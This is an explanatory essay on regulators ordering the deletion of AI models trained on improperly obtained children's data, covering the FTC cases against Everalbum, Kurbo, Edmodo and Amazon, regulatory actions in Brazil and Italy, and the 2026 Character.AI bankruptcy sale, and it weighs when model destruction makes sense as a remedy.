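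The case was not specifically about children, but the order protects any identifiable person whose face a user uploaded. If Maya's father had stored her first-day photo in Ever, the order would have covered her, though the children's privacy rule would not have.

FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the clause an "important course correction". According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online supplement, he was contrasting it with earlier settlements, including one in which Google paid $170 million over children's data but kept its algorithms. The FTC's 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms, although the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), writing from a business perspective, thought the later order was the first to require deletion of work derived from improperly obtained data.

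By the time the order became final in May 2021, Everalbum had closed Ever and was selling face recognition under the name Paravision. JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology* reports the company's statement that its most recent model did not use Ever users' data. That statement seems to be the only public sign of compliance. If it is true, the order probably had little effect on the company, which already had a replacement model.

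### Kurbo and Edmodo

Kurbo was a weight-loss app that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed to children as young as eight. The FTC (2022) alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children to claim they were over 13. Hundreds of users who did so between 2014 and 2019 later corrected their birth dates and kept their access, so WW's own records showed they were too young.

Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies the WW settlement as the first to require model deletion under the children's privacy law. WW could keep a child's data if a parent consented afterwards. It also had to tell the FTC how many accounts it had notified, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's summary. The FTC's announcement does not identify any model that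 WW had built with the data, and a food diary may not have needed one, so WW may have had no model to delete.

The FTC accused Edmodo, which ran virtual classrooms for US schools, of using pupils' data for advertising while telling teachers that they were "solely" responsible for complying with the children's privacy rule. The deletion clause in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) is narrower than Everalbum's. It covers only models that used under-13s' data without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation, so a company can keep a model if it shows that it had permission to use the data.

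Edmodo had to report how many accounts gave permission, refused or did not reply. It also had to swear that it had destroyed the models the order covered, but it did not have to list its models or the accounts whose data each was trained on. It had left the US market around September 2022, eight months before the government filed the order. There seems to be no public account of what it destroyed.

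### Alexa kept its models

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, recorded children's requests, and Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely unless a parent deleted them. The FTC's complaint alleged that even then Amazon sometimes failed to delete everything (Schuster, 2023). According to Willkie (2023), a law firm, the FTC also alleged that Amazon used transcripts of voice requests to train later versions of Alexa without disclosing it. Children's recordings were valuable for training because children sound different from adults.

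Amazon had to find inactive child profiles and delete their information. The FTC announced that the company could no longer train its algorithms on the data it had to delete. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* defines the covered products broadly, including services that the data has "improved or enhanced". But the limits apply to future training, and Amazon did not have to destroy the versions of Alexa already trained on the recordings.

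Amazon said it would remove child profiles that had been inactive for more than 18 months unless parents wanted to keep them. It does not seem to have published how many it removed.

All four companies settled, so no court decided in these cases whether the FTC can have a model destroyed over its owner's objection. A company that contested such an order might cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that one of the statutes behind the Edmodo order does not let the agency recover money from wrongdoers. The company could argue that destroying a valuable model amounts to the same thing. The FTC could answer that destroying the model only stops the company from continuing to benefit from a violation.

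### Brazil and Italy

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using personal data from its platforms to train generative AI, and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for noncompliance. The order did not require Meta to delete models. One of the ANPD's reasons was that Meta was processing children's and teenagers' data without adequate safeguards.

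The authority lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify people and make it easier to object. Meta still could not train on data from the accounts of under-18s until the authority decided the case. This restriction, like Meta's later policy in Europe, apparently doesn't cover children who appear in their parents' public photos.

In April 2025 Italy's regulator fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for having no effective age check. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model, so the fine did not settle what should happen to that model.

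### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had little to sell except its app, its AI models and its users' conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Many chats cover self-harm, eating disorders or sex, and each is linked to the user's profile and IP address.

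When a company's privacy policy rules out selling personal information, US bankruptcy law allows a sale only with extra safeguards, such as a consumer privacy ombudsman who advises the judge. Character.AI told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The office pointed out that a chatbot had told users it would share nothing without their explicit permission. Lucy Thomson has been the ombudsman in the case since November 18.

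The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI chose it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. Under the signed contract, described in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), Character.AI's assurances about users' consent and about minors expire when the sale closes. The contract also requires a court order that lets the chats move without anyone's further consent and frees the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

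According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected and asked the court to exclude children's chats from any sale. They also asked it to exclude the models trained on sensitive data, citing Everalbum and Kurbo.

On December 2, Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The buyer would get the brand, the apps and the AI models, but not the accounts of under-18s or their associated data.

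That concession covers the chats but not the models. If a fifteen-year-old told a character about her eating disorder and the company trained on the conversation, the buyer would not get the chat but would still get whatever the model learned from it. In a disclosure Jones cites, Character.AI acknowledges that it trains on users' interactions and that the data may include personal information. Jones says it is an open question whether the company trained on the chats of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024.

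Judging by evidence from other models, an outsider probably could not extract most of these conversations, because each appears only once. The benefit the company gained is therefore a stronger reason to exclude the models than the risk of leaks. Jones likewise argues that later changes to a model would not undo the commercial benefit of unlawful training.

The concession also relies on self-reported ages. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, describes the 2.1 million as accounts whose users declared that they were under 18. If one in twenty of the other 18.9 million accounts belonged to a child who had claimed to be an adult, the buyer would receive the chats of about 945,000 children. A user who was fifteen in 2023 and is eighteen now would presumably also count as an adult, and her old chats would be transferred with her account.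 The company has not promised to destroy the minors' data that it withholds from the buyer.

The court has scheduled the sale hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale by about December 31. As of December 5, the judge had not decided whether the models could be sold. An earlier FTC order would have strengthened the states' position. The FTC's order against Everalbum, for example, binds "successors and assigns" (whoever takes over the business) and requires the company to tell the FTC about a bankruptcy within 14 days. Without such an order, a regulator might have to start again against a buyer who bought the models free of earlier claims, and it is unclear how much those sale terms would limit the regulator.

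### When does destroying a model make sense?

The argument for deletion is that a fine alone may be a cheap price for a useful model. A company that weighs the risk coldly would compare its gain with:

expected cost = chance of detection × (fine + cost of replacing the model)

Suppose a reading app could gain $2 million by training a speech recogniser on children's recordings without asking their parents. If the chance of detection is 10% and the fine is $1.5 million, as it was for WW, the expected cost is only $150,000. If the company would also lose a model that costs $30 million to replace, the expected cost rises to $3.15 million, which is more than it would gain. The World Privacy Forum makes the same argument on grounds of fairness, since the model is what the company gained from using the photos improperly.

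Destroying the model suits this app well because the model learned mostly from the children's recordings, the company knows where the recordings came from, and few other people depend on the model.

A general chatbot is different because children's data may be a tiny share of its training set. Suppose a developer spent $50 million training one on 15 trillion tokens, including 3 billion from under-13s' chats collected without parental consent. Those chats are 0.02% of the training set, or $10,000 of the cost if every token counts equally. They may be worth much more than that to a company that wants teenage users, but an order covering any model built "in part" on them would require deleting the whole model, along with what it learned from the other 99.98% of the data. Everyone who uses the chatbot lawfully would also lose it, including children whose parents did consent.

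A penalty that severe may also fail to deter, because regulators will hesitate to use it. In these cases the FTC ordered the owners of a photo app, a diet app and a school platform that had already left the country to destroy any models the orders covered, but it let Amazon keep Alexa's models. The FTC may have had other reasons, but the largest developers could reasonably conclude that they are safe from the penalty. Companies that do receive an order can sometimes comply easily by switching to a newer model, as Paravision did. A model trained on the output of a destroyed one might also fall outside an order, unless the order defines the models it covers as broadly as Amazon's does.

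A regulator could instead match the order to the stage at which the data entered.

| Where the children's data entered | What a regulator could order | What records it would need |
|---|---|---|
| A small model built mainly on that data | Destroy the model | A list of the datasets behind each model |
| Fine-tuning of a general model | Return to the version before fine-tuning and repeat the step without the data | Saved earlier versions and the fine-tuning data |
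| Pretraining, in a known dataset | Pay for the use, leave the data out of the next model and retire the old one by a fixed date | The source, date and permissions of each dataset |
| Pretraining, with no trace | Search the corpus before any further training | Whatever the company has kept |

If fine-tuning cost $1 million of the $50 million, repeating only that step would cost a fiftieth as much as starting again. This works only if the company saved the model as it was before fine-tuning and the children's chats were not used in pretraining.

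Character.AI may have the records needed for such an order. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants the court to review them before any sale. If they are accurate, the judge could use them to identify which models trained on minors' chats and exclude only those from the sale.

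Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include whether the data contains personal information, but not the ages of the people concerned. The law firm Weil (2025) suggests in its guidance that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model should have to disclose only the data it added. The developer of a reading app built on a general model could therefore document its own recordings carefully and still know nothing about any children whose data was used to train that model.

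Good records also put a company at a disadvantage, because they are the evidence that a model falls under an order, while a company that kept none can claim not to know. Regulators could remove the incentive to keep poor records by presuming that a company trained its model on all the children's data it held at the time, unless its records show otherwise.
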